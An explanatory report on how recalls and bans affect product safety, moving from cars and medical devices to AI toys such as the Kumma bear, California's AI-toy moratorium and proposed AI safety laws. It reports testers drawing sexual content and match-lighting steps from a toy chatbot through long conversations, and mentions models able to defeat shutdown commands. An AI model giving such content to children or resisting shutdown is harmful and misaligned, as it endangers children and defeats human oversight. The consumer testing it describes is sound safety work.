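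In the later version of their study, Stern and her co-authors found no link between how long a firm took to bring out its next device after a recall and the quality of that device. If firms had used the extra weeks to improve their designs, the devices that took longest should have been the best. The team concluded that the delay came mostly from distraction, because engineers and managers who would have been designing the next device were busy repairing the last one. An industry executive told them that firms could avoid this by keeping a separate recall staff.

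Galasso and Luo's evidence is more encouraging. Devices that firms introduced during a lawsuit generated fewer reports of harm than those introduced before it, and devices introduced after it ended generated fewer still. Injuries and deaths also made up a smaller share of the reports. But nobody knows how many patients received each device, so the devices with fewer reports may simply have been used less. Doctors may also have kept the sickest patients away from products in the news. The patent figures avoid both problems because they do not depend on use. Galasso and Luo searched the titles and abstracts of 114,000 patents for words such as "safe" or "failure", and found that firms were more likely to file safety-related patents while they were being sued. The increase ended with the lawsuits. It is reassuring that the two measures agree, since they have different flaws.

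The most direct test of whether products improve comes from cars. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) followed 27 makes, covering about 95% of American passenger car sales, from 1995 to 2011. They measured the size of each make's recalls relative to its sales in the previous year, and compared each make with itself as that figure changed. They measured reliability with an annual survey of the problems owners report in the first 90 days, and harm by the injuries caused by vehicle faults rather than by drivers.

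Larger recalls led to better cars, but not by much. A rise of one standard deviation in recall size, equal to about four times a make's annual sales, cut reported problems in the following year by 2.8 per 100 cars. Scores in the sample typically varied by about 28. An ordinary recall year, in which a make recalled cars equal to 88% of its annual sales, would by the same estimate bring an improvement of about 0.6 problems per 100 cars:

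0.684 × 0.88 ≈ 0.6

The year after that, injuries per million cars sold fell by 3.6 to 6.7 from an average of about 70, depending on how one combines the estimates. The number of recalls fell by about 0.4 from an average of 7.3 a year.

This improvement may not come from redesign. Carmakers take years to develop a new model, so an improvement within about twelve months more likely comes from better parts or closer inspection. Repairing the recalled cars would prevent injuries even if the next model was no better. A make may also have its largest recall after an unusually bad year and then drift back towards normal. The reliability survey is the strongest evidence of learning because it covers all of a make's new cars, including models outside the recall, but it counts minor faults such as rattles as well as dangerous ones such as failing brakes.

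Not every carmaker improved. Makes whose models shared the most factories and parts improved the most, presumably because a fix for one model also worked in others. Makes that shared the least showed no clear improvement. The brands with the best reputations didn't either, perhaps because customers forgave them. Their result suggests that outside pressure matters even when a firm can choose how to respond, and it fits the idea behind the Porter hypothesis that firms overlook improvements until something forces them to look.

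### How far these results apply to bans

None of these studies covers a ban on a consumer product. A recall takes one firm's model off the market but leaves every firm, including that one, free to sell the same kind of product. Large device makers sped up after a competitor's recall because hospitals still wanted the product. If a ban covers the whole category, competitors have no customers to win unless they can offer something outside the ban's definition, as the makers of PCB substitutes did. The finding that competitors step in therefore applies much better to a ban on an ingredient or a mechanism than to a ban on every product that serves a given purpose.

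Recalls are also more routine than bans. Firms in the device study averaged about 13 in two years, and most carried on as before. Estimates based on ordinary recalls therefore cannot show how a firm like R.B. Jarts, the lawn dart maker, will respond to losing its only product. Warnings about a drug that provides a large part of a company's income may be a closer match. The drug makers' response suggests that a firm with money or credit will look for another source of revenue, and that it may find it cheaper to buy one than to fix its existing product.

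Many recalls have nothing to do with design. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a study of food recalls, distinguishes design flaws from manufacturing failures and notes that recalls of cars, devices and consumer products include both. A toy recalled for lead paint, for example, needs different paint but can keep its shape. Bans usually target the design itself, so studies of recalls may understate how much redesign a withdrawal can prompt when the design is at fault. The selection effect in bans biases estimates in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

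If firms do learn less when they are forced to act, they should learn least from a ban. But much of the delay in Galasso and Luo's study came from waiting for a dispute to end, and a final ban with a clear definition could end the dispute sooner than seven years of lawsuits over a product still on sale. The effects of a 2008 Supreme Court ruling give some support to this. The court held that devices with full premarket approval are exempt from state lawsuits over features the FDA has reviewed, which usually means the design. Lawsuits against those devices fell relative to lawsuits against other high-risk devices, and the lawsuits that remained were no longer associated with fewer new products. Galasso and Luo suspect that these were mostly about manufacturing faults, which would give firms less reason to hold back a new design.

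A ban may also affect firms whose products it doesn't cover. Viscusi, who found so little benefit in the CPSC's rules, studied large American firms with Michael Moore in 1993 and found that those facing higher liability insurance premiums generally spent more on research. That is only a correlation, but Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that patenting of medical devices fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, compared with states that did not. The prospect of liability seems to encourage safer design, even though an actual lawsuit slows it down. A ban on one product might similarly lead makers of related products to fix theirs before regulators act, and a study that looked only at firms whose products were banned would miss this effect.

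## AI toys and chatbots pulled from sale, and what their makers did next

AI products have no equivalent of the government databases that record failures in cars and medical devices, so the evidence comes from a handful of cases, mostly documented by consumer groups and journalists. Unlike the maker of a crib or sleeper, the maker of a chatbot toy can change how it behaves without touching the units already in people's homes. The toy sends a child's words over the internet to software on a company's servers, which produces the reply.

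### What testers got a teddy bear to talk about

Kumma is a stuffed bear with a speaker zipped inside, which the Singapore company FoloToy sells for $99. In 2025 it ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, though owners could choose another model on a web page. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) compared Kumma with two rivals, a small robot called Miko 3 and Curio's stuffed rocket, Grok. They also bought a fourth toy but could not test it because it would not stay online long enough.

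The researchers asked each toy about knives, matches, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In the short exchanges, all three toys mostly changed the subject or suggested asking an adult, although Kumma, the bear, also listed likely places to find knives, pills and matches. When the researchers switched Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

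Kumma's responses were much worse in long conversations. After a researcher mentioned "kink", it described several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other sessions, it brought up teacher-student and parent-child role play unprompted.

An adult researcher had raised the subject and, in the most explicit conversation, kept returning to it. PIRG conceded that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. The finding is still serious because the bear introduced sexual ideas the researcher had not mentioned, and companion toys are designed for long conversations. OpenAI had acknowledged that August that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

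Kumma was more like a drop-side crib than a lawn dart, in that competitors already sold toys that avoided its worst fault. Grok kept to its limits even in long sessions. Miko 3 retained almost no memory from one question to the next, which made it a duller companion but left conversations little chance to drift.

### A week off the market

OpenAI cut off FoloToy the day after the report appeared (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit of the whole range (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*). No regulator took part. Some news stories called the suspension a recall, but FoloToy's announcements dealt with sales, not with bears that families already owned.

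FoloToy resumed sales after what it called "a full week of rigorous review", according to Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*. The company said it had strengthened its content moderation and sent new safety rules to the toys through its cloud system. It did the review itself and named no outside tester.

FoloToy took a week to start selling again, while Glas waited five years for the FDA. FoloToy was faster partly because software is quick to change and partly because it didn't need anyone's permission to resume sales.

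### Which company's chatbot was in the bear?

FoloToy's website was inconsistent about which AI the returned bear used. Gizmodo found that the site still described the toys as "powered by GPT-4o", and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. AFP, the French news agency, found that the site named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance (eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*). By March 2026 FoloToy was advertising a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

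FoloToy's claim may have been false, or the company may have opened a new account under another name, which PIRG had shown would be easy. When PIRG's researchers signed up as developers with five AI companies, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, according to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under fifteen minutes each. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's models.

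Companies that supply AI models can therefore put little pressure at present on a toy maker that does not want to improve. Implant makers brought out fewer new products after DuPont and other suppliers cut them off, but FoloToy was selling again within about ten days of losing its main supplier, because other models were easy to get. Being able to switch also spared a small firm from ruin.

The confusion also makes it hard to say whether the withdrawal pushed FoloToy to fix its product by writing better rules, or whether FoloToy just moved to a model with stricter filters, in which case the improvement came from another company.

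### The retests

PIRG tested Kumma again and reported in December 2025 that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kink. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) summarises PIRG's November 2026 results for seven toys, in which Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

| Toy | PIRG's findings in 2025 | PIRG's findings in November 2026 |
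|---|---|---|
| Kumma (FoloToy) | Explicit sexual talk; where to find knives and how to light matches | Cut off inappropriate talk, including in long chats |
| Smart AI Bunny (Alilo) | Discussed "kink" | Explicit sexual advice; where to find knives and bleach |
| Grok (Curio) | Held its limits on mature topics; listened without a button or wake word | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |

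Kumma's redesign was in its software, and an outside group found the new version better in two rounds of testing a year apart. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the bear had failed across several long sessions before the fix and then did well in both later rounds.

However, FoloToy knew which subjects PIRG would raise, so it could have fixed those and little else. A handful of clean conversations is also limited evidence for a product whose answers vary. If a toy gave an explicit answer in one long conversation out of fifty, a tester would get through ten conversations without an explicit answer about 82% of the time (0.98^10). Unlike a crib, an AI toy can also change after it passes a test, because the maker can update its software. A bear that passed in November may be running on another model by Christmas.

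Alilo's bunny is the closest available comparison. PIRG publicly criticised Alilo in December 2025, a month after FoloToy, and Alilo also promised a rigorous review. A year later its bunny, marketed for children as young as three, failed again. "Whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient," PIRG wrote. One difference is that FoloToy had stopped selling its toy and lost its supplier, OpenAI. OpenAI could not cut off Alilo as easily, since by its own account it had no direct relationship with the company and saw no traffic from Alilo's domain, even though Alilo advertised an OpenAI model. Two toys are too few to show that the withdrawal made the difference, but Alilo's case gives reason to doubt that bad publicity reliably leads to a fix.

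The improvement did not spread to the rest of the market either. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, gave PIRG's testers sexually explicit answers and a ten-point list of places to find knives. Child safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site that month.

No one knows whether children came to less harm. PIRG measured what the toys would talk about when adults tested them, and there is no count of children who followed a toy's advice about matches. Testers also disagree on what to measure. PIRG judged Curio's and Miko's toys to have the stronger safeguards in 2025. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that rates media for families, tested a different Curio toy along with toys from Miko and a third company, Bondu, and judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children.

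### California closes the market until 2031

Testers still disagreed about AI toys when California's Senate Bill 867, by Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, became law on 10 September 2026. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make or sell a toy that includes a "companion chatbot". The law expires on 1 January 2031. According to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867* (2026), it was not an urgency bill, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Californian shops can still sell the toys this Christmas.

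The act contains no test that a toy could pass and no office that a maker could apply to, so it bans toys with excellent safeguards along with those that have none. Legislators also did not assign any agency to write a standard during the four years. By contrast, the CPSC's ban on dive sticks exempted flexible sticks and specified exactly how flexible they had to be.

The definition of a toy changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The California Legislature's first draft (2025) covered products for children aged 12 and under, a later version covered everyone under 18, and the final one covers physical products for play by children under 16. Legislators also replaced a test based on what the manufacturer "designed or intended" with the words "designed, marketed, or manufactured". This makes it harder to avoid the rules by relabelling a toy. Many of the Amazon listings that the safety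 groups found promoted toys for children as young as three but gave the age setting as 16 to 18, which a seller could have cited under the earlier wording as proof of what it intended.

The definition of a companion chatbot leaves more room for interpretation. It covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The act exempts certain video game characters that can discuss only the game, as well as voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotions. A maker might therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover a toy that answers questions about dinosaurs but has no memory. A court would have to decide, since a toy may seem like a friend even if it remembers nothing. If the argument succeeded, the ban would unintentionally reward makers for removing memory. The Miko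 3 case suggests that this would make some conversations safer, but it wouldn't stop a toy without memory from explaining matches to a child.

Enforcement depends on civil lawsuits. A successful plaintiff can recover legal fees plus actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The $1,000 is ten times the price of a Kumma. But parents who went looking for an AI toy may not want to sue the seller, and a judgment against a small overseas company is hard to collect.

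### The argument over the moratorium

Padilla argues that companies have flooded the market with toys that lack proper safeguards for children (Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*). He wants time to write standards before the toys become common, as do paediatricians and Children Now, a Californian advocacy group. A moratorium appeals partly because the worst harms may be slow to appear. A toy that tells a child where the knives are has an obvious fault, but nobody knows how years of talking to an artificial friend affect a small child, and R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on these toys, warns that nobody will know until the first generation raised with the toys grows up.

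Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, makes the best-argued criticism in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026). He points to Kumma as proof that scrutiny works, since testers found a fault, named the company and got it fixed within weeks without a ban. He also compares two hypothetical toys, one that lets parents read every conversation and deletes the record after 90 days, and one that does neither. The law forbids both, so a company gains nothing by building the first. The free-market Reason Foundation made the same argument to legislators in March, in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). It added that lawmakers would be no closer to a set of rules when the ban expired, and that the industry might by then lack investment.

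Makers still have some incentive to compete on safety, so the claim that the law removes "any incentive" goes too far. About one American in nine lives in California, and makers can still sell to the rest of the country and abroad, where parents and testers will judge them. But the law certainly adds no incentive, and the prospect of returning to California in 2031 gives makers less reason to improve safety than it might. The wait itself is tolerable. If a company expects to earn 10% a year on its money, a dollar of Californian sales at the start of 2031 is worth about 68 cents at the start of 2027 (1 ÷ 1.1^4). The bigger problem is that a careless company can return on the same day, under the same conditions, as one that spent four years on safety. Unless lawmakers adopt a standard before then, waiting is cheaper than investing in safety.

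Four years would be long enough to write a standard if someone were assigned the job. In 2008 Congress ordered the CPSC to write a crib standard, and the agency finished it in 2010. Padilla's supporters can fairly reply that an expiry date gives legislators a reason to act, but nothing in the legislation ensures that they will.

The same scrutiny failed with Alilo, which weakens Hinduja's point about Kumma. FoloToy also withdrew its products for a week before it returned with a safer bear, so the case is hardly evidence against withdrawals. It better supports a short withdrawal that ends when someone shows that the fault is gone. On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts made a similar request, asking Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent testing shows that the toys are safe. Neither company agreed to do so. Amazon replied that it requires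 sellers to comply with the law, and eBay that it keeps its policies under review.

The two sides also differ over what children will use instead. Hinduja notes that a child without an AI bear may still have a phone, and that in a national study three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot. Nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. This is a good reason to worry about thirteen-year-olds, but makers sell most of these toys for much younger children. A four-year-old who does not get a talking bear will probably get an ordinary one. For that age group, the ban may work like the one on padded crib bumpers, which were best replaced with nothing.

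### Fourteen children and a misheard sentence

Hinduja describes a study in which University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 young children play with a leading AI toy. When a three-year-old said, "I'm sad," the toy misheard, described itself as happy and changed the subject.

A study of fourteen children with one toy cannot show how often this happens or whether it does lasting damage, but it is useful because it found a kind of failure that PIRG's questions would miss. Every word the toy spoke was suitable for a three-year-old, so a company that designed its product to pass tests about knives and sex would have had no reason to notice the problem. Makers of children's sleepwear similarly met a fire test and paid no attention to the chemicals they used.

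The Cambridge team asked for enforceable standards rather than a ban, along with tests with real children before a toy goes on sale and labels that tell parents what a toy records and the age for which the maker tested it. Hinduja reads this as support for keeping the toys on the market, and argues, correctly, that an afternoon in a laboratory cannot replace observing a year of ordinary use. But that observation need not involve every family that buys a toy. Researchers could follow a few hundred volunteers whose parents have given informed consent, and the results could inform a standard before general sale. California's ban on making and selling the toys would complicate such a trial, and legislators could usefully have exempted it.

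### Italy and ChatGPT, four weeks in 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did specify what a company had to change before its product could return. On 31 March 2023 it announced an order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting such data to train its models, told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages even though its own terms set a minimum of 13. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response.

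In April the Garante published a list of the changes it required, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after explaining more fully how it used personal data and giving Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used for training. Italian users now had to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent.

OpenAI itself therefore returned quickly with a changed product, as people who stress the conditions for return would predict. It changed the notices, the forms and the sign-up page. The Garante did not ask for a safer model or test one, although proposals to license or test powerful models would require this. A ten-year-old could get past the age check by clicking a button. The authority welcomed the changes but kept its investigation open, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because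 the service had launched without proper age checks. OpenAI said it would appeal.

Many users in Italy did not wait for the block on ChatGPT to end. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe, using their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made much more use of tools for getting around internet blocks. Such tools make a national block on an online service far easier to evade than a ban on a crib. The recovery may mean that programmers regained access to ChatGPT or that they relearned how to work without it.

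### Character.AI ends open chat for teenagers

Character.AI, an American company, lets people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. Families had sued it, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself in 2024 after months of talking with one of its chatbots. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then closed the feature to them by 25 November.

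Character.AI offered minors Stories in place of open-ended chat. In Stories, a teenager picks characters and a type of plot, then makes choices as the tale unfolds. This is probably safer, because a guided plot leaves less room for a conversation to drift towards self-harm. But it is a different product and not a full replacement, since someone who wanted a confidant can't use a branching story for that purpose. The company had no regulator's test to meet, and it announced no condition on which open chat would return.

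The withdrawal works only if the company knows who is under 18. Character.AI said it would estimate ages with its own software and outside age-checking services. This is a stronger barrier than Italy's button, but the company profits from adult users and also decides which users count as adults. It had estimated that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so excluding them cost it much less than it would have cost a toy maker.

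Some of the teenagers no doubt took up Stories, and others presumably gave a false age or moved to another chatbot. Switching took no more effort than opening a different app, since general-purpose assistants were free to use on a phone. Character.AI can see how many under-18 accounts became inactive that November, but learning where those teenagers went would require a survey that followed them across services.

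## What the record implies for selling AI products on safety conditions

California closed its market to AI toys, and Italy told one company what to change before its chatbot could return. Both acted on products already on sale. Other lawmakers want to act earlier and more widely by letting companies sell AI systems only after they meet safety conditions. By December 2026 the European Union had passed such a law, six American companies had signed a set of promises at the White House, and Congress had an outline and a full bill to consider. These schemes differ most in whether a company can find out in advance what it has to show.

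### What Europe asks before sale

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, based on what they can do. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The act bans some uses outright. Since February 2025, for example, nobody may sell a system that exploits children's vulnerability in a way likely to cause them significant harm. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it gave the example of a talking toy that encourages children to behave dangerously. Amendments in 2026 added restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. A company cannot make a banned use legal by meeting safety conditions. But the ban applies only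 to the use, so the company may sell the same model for other purposes, much as makers of gas fires could go on selling embers without asbestos.

The checks before sale apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems in eight listed categories, such as tools for hiring, marking exams and scoring credit. Their makers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, provide for human oversight, and assess the system against these duties before selling it. In most of the categories, the company does the assessment itself. The act therefore requires less of a company selling hiring software than American law requires of a crib maker, who must send samples to an accredited outside laboratory.

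These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the remaining high-risk deadlines to August 2028, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The main reason was that the technical standards, which would turn general duties into tests, were not ready. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only bought itself time. Companies know which areas the EU's requirements will cover, but they still lack much of the detail they would need to design products that meet them.

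### Promises and proposals in Washington

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement about the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new legal requirements.

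The signatories did not set a score that a model must reach. The outside auditor checks whether a company's controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), so a company could pass with controls that work as intended but set too low a standard. The signatories also did not define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two companies could keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the definition is in fact missing.

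Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) offers "an early outline" with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside the companies, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The outline covers who would examine firms and roughly how long that would take, but not yet the standard they would have to meet.

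Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. They may fare better from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to remain unenthusiastic.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and a review process. Firms would then have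 to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it was unlikely to pass when introduced, according to the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

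| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | A test to design for | A way back to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, banned uses | In force | None | None for that use; other uses stay open |
| EU, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 | General duties; technical standards are late | Correct the system and assess it again |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | None in the text | Nobody can lose access, so none is needed |
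| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Outside testing, no pass mark yet | Not yet spelled out |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | None until the new department writes rules | Federal approval for advanced AI, none for superintelligence |

None of the five gives a company a published test with a numerical threshold, like the one dive stick makers had in 2000.

### Would having to prove safety make firms invest in it?

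Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says companies now build AI systems that nobody fully understands, then look for bad behaviour and train it away. He would rather they built systems they can show in advance will stay within limits, as engineers have to do for aircraft and nuclear power stations. If the law demanded this, companies that could not show it would be unable to sell their systems, which would give them a strong reason to spend money on finding out how.

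This is pure technology forcing, and the product record supports it. Ashford and colleagues found that firms were most inventive when existing technology could not satisfy the rule. Glas built a compulsory age lock when it had no better argument for its fruit flavours, while Juul, which had good evidence for menthol, made its lock optional.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that firms also invest in safety when no law requires it, through what he calls the "Race to the Top." When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, he says, some job candidates choose it over competitors for that reason. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and other companies then become more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own firm's influence, and he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation.

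Most household products in the United States have no mandatory safety standard, and the CPSC must defer to a voluntary one if it is adequate. Casar was therefore wrong to tell reporters that leaving safety to companies' own commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". One voluntary standard made baby walkers much safer years before any federal rule did, while another allowed the slope of the Rock 'n Play. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could turn out like either of these.

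The best objection to Russell is that no agreed test exists. Crib makers know that a machine will shake each side 9,000 times in each direction, but nobody can specify an equivalent test for a chatbot that millions of people use for different things. A law that demands proof no one can give is a flat ban in practice. In the simple model of a firm's choice, the chance of approval is then close to zero, so firms leave the market or evade the law. Russell's side can answer that the problem lies with today's systems, which is a reason to build different ones. But a push for safer designs can take a long time to change what firms sell. The government began pushing for airbags in 1969, and well over a decade later carmakers could still sell cars without them.

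Whether AI firms could meet a requirement to prove safety depends largely on how literally a regulator takes the word "proof". For Glas's vape, the FDA accepted a small trial, acknowledged the remaining risk that teenagers would unlock the device, and attached conditions. A similar requirement for AI is feasible now. It would put less pressure on firms than Russell wants, but it would not shut them out of the market while they worked on safety.

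Buyers can also get around restrictions. Vapers went to illegal disposables when legal flavours disappeared, and Italians turned to tools that bypassed the block on ChatGPT. AI makes this easier still, because a user needs only a browser to reach a foreign service and can run a downloadable model on their own computer with no company involved. The problem is smaller for AI toys, which still pass through ports, warehouses and Amazon listings, where officials can stop them. A broad ban on another physical product, fruit-flavoured vapes, nearly ended shop sales in Massachusetts. Downloadable models are the hardest to control, because the developer can neither recall nor update them once people have copies. Any condition therefore has to apply before release, which strengthens the argument for testing these models first but does nothing about developers abroad. For that reason, Sanders and Casar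 want international agreements. Amodei wants coordination with China, though he opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

The last common objection is that safety conditions favour big firms. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing a talking toy costs $150,000. A company that sells 500,000 toys pays 30 cents per toy, while one that sells 5,000 pays $30, about a third of the price of a Kumma. Desai also warns that if small firms cannot afford assurance, the rules will leave gaps in the market. Europe has responded by simplifying some duties for smaller organisations. This helps small firms, but it could also relax the rules for companies like FoloToy, the small firm that makes Kumma, and Puff Bar, which was also small. A better remedy is for the regulator to run the testing or pay for part of it, so that the cost does not depend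 on a company's size.

### Can anyone make a safe version?

For lawn darts the answer was no, and for cribs it was yes. AI has examples of both, sometimes in the same bill.

Sanders and Casar's department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as defeating a shutdown command or making unauthorised cyberattacks. Hardly any customer wants a model that resists being switched off, so removing that ability, like removing the rigid plastic from a dive stick, would disappoint few buyers. Engineers may not be able to remove it reliably, however. The bill also covers any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, notes that the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The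 sponsors said in September that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would outlaw products already on sale because of an ability closely tied to what makes them useful to programmers.

The sponsors may still be right, because a product can be useful yet too dangerous to sell. But nobody should expect their ban to produce a safer model that does the same job. They would have to defend it as people defend the lawn dart ban, by arguing that the world is better off without the product.

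Companies and regulators will find it hard to tell the two kinds of ability apart in advance. The CPSC's engineers could work out the pressure a dart would put on a skull by using a dart and a skull-shaped target. With AI, the same skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair systems, so a company that removes it may lose both uses.

### Software that changes after approval

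A company that runs a chatbot can correct every copy within days, as FoloToy did, while a crib maker that discovers a fault has to find the families who own the crib. In this respect, safety conditions on sales should work better for AI than for physical products, because a good firm that fails a test need not stay off the market for long.

The same speed makes approval less meaningful. The FDA treats any modification of an authorised vape as a new product. If a regulator did the same with a chatbot that its maker improves every four weeks, and each review took twelve weeks, each version would be three versions out of date by the time it was approved. Users would also wait twelve weeks for safety fixes. Companies would respond by saving up their changes or by describing them as too small to need review.

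The AI Act takes a middle course, requiring a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification" but not after changes that the maker planned and assessed at the outset. Firms can update within limits they declare beforehand, but the Act relies on them to notice when they exceed those limits, and they will have a commercial reason not to. Regular retesting is a useful supplement. Desai describes a new scheme for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) in which testers return every quarter.

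Makers can also change the AI model in a product, and outsiders could not establish which one the talking bear Kumma was using. After such a change, a bear's laboratory certificate may describe a product that no longer exists, whereas an inspector could still measure a crib whose maker had changed suppliers.

European law partly covers responsibility for products built on another company's AI system. A company takes on the original provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system, substantially changes it, or adapts it to a high-risk use, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. So a small firm cannot avoid these duties by blaming a large supplier. But the supplier may change the model without the firm's knowledge, leaving the firm responsible for behaviour it did not choose. A rule for finished products would need to require makers to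 record which model version they use, and suppliers to give notice before replacing it. Similarly, American makers of children's products must already retest them after a material change.

### What a test can cover

A test for a walker can be simple because the worst accident is known, but general-purpose AI has no single worst accident. The signatories of the White House accord listed cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. Tests for these risks would not have caught the toy that cheerfully changed the subject when a three-year-old said he was sad. The AI Act avoids this problem by regulating uses, so a hiring tool is assessed on hiring. This works for products with one purpose but fails for an assistant that both drafts job adverts and discusses a teenager's despair.

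AI also gives different answers to the same question, so a tester needs many attempts. Suppose that a toy says something unacceptable in one long conversation out of 1,000. To have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, a laboratory needs about 3,000 conversations, because

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05.

No laboratory could afford to test 3,000 cribs, but software can simulate a child and hold the conversations needed to test an AI product overnight. AI is easier to test than furniture in this respect, if the simulated child talks like a real one.

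Someone still has to choose how many failures the test allows. If it allows none, a much better toy, with one bad conversation in 10,000, would pass a test of 3,000 conversations only 74% of the time. If it allows one, that toy would pass 96% of the time, but the worse toy's chance of passing would rise to 20%. A toy that passes can also still do harm. If 50,000 children each had one long conversation a day with the better toy, about five of them would hear something unacceptable every day.

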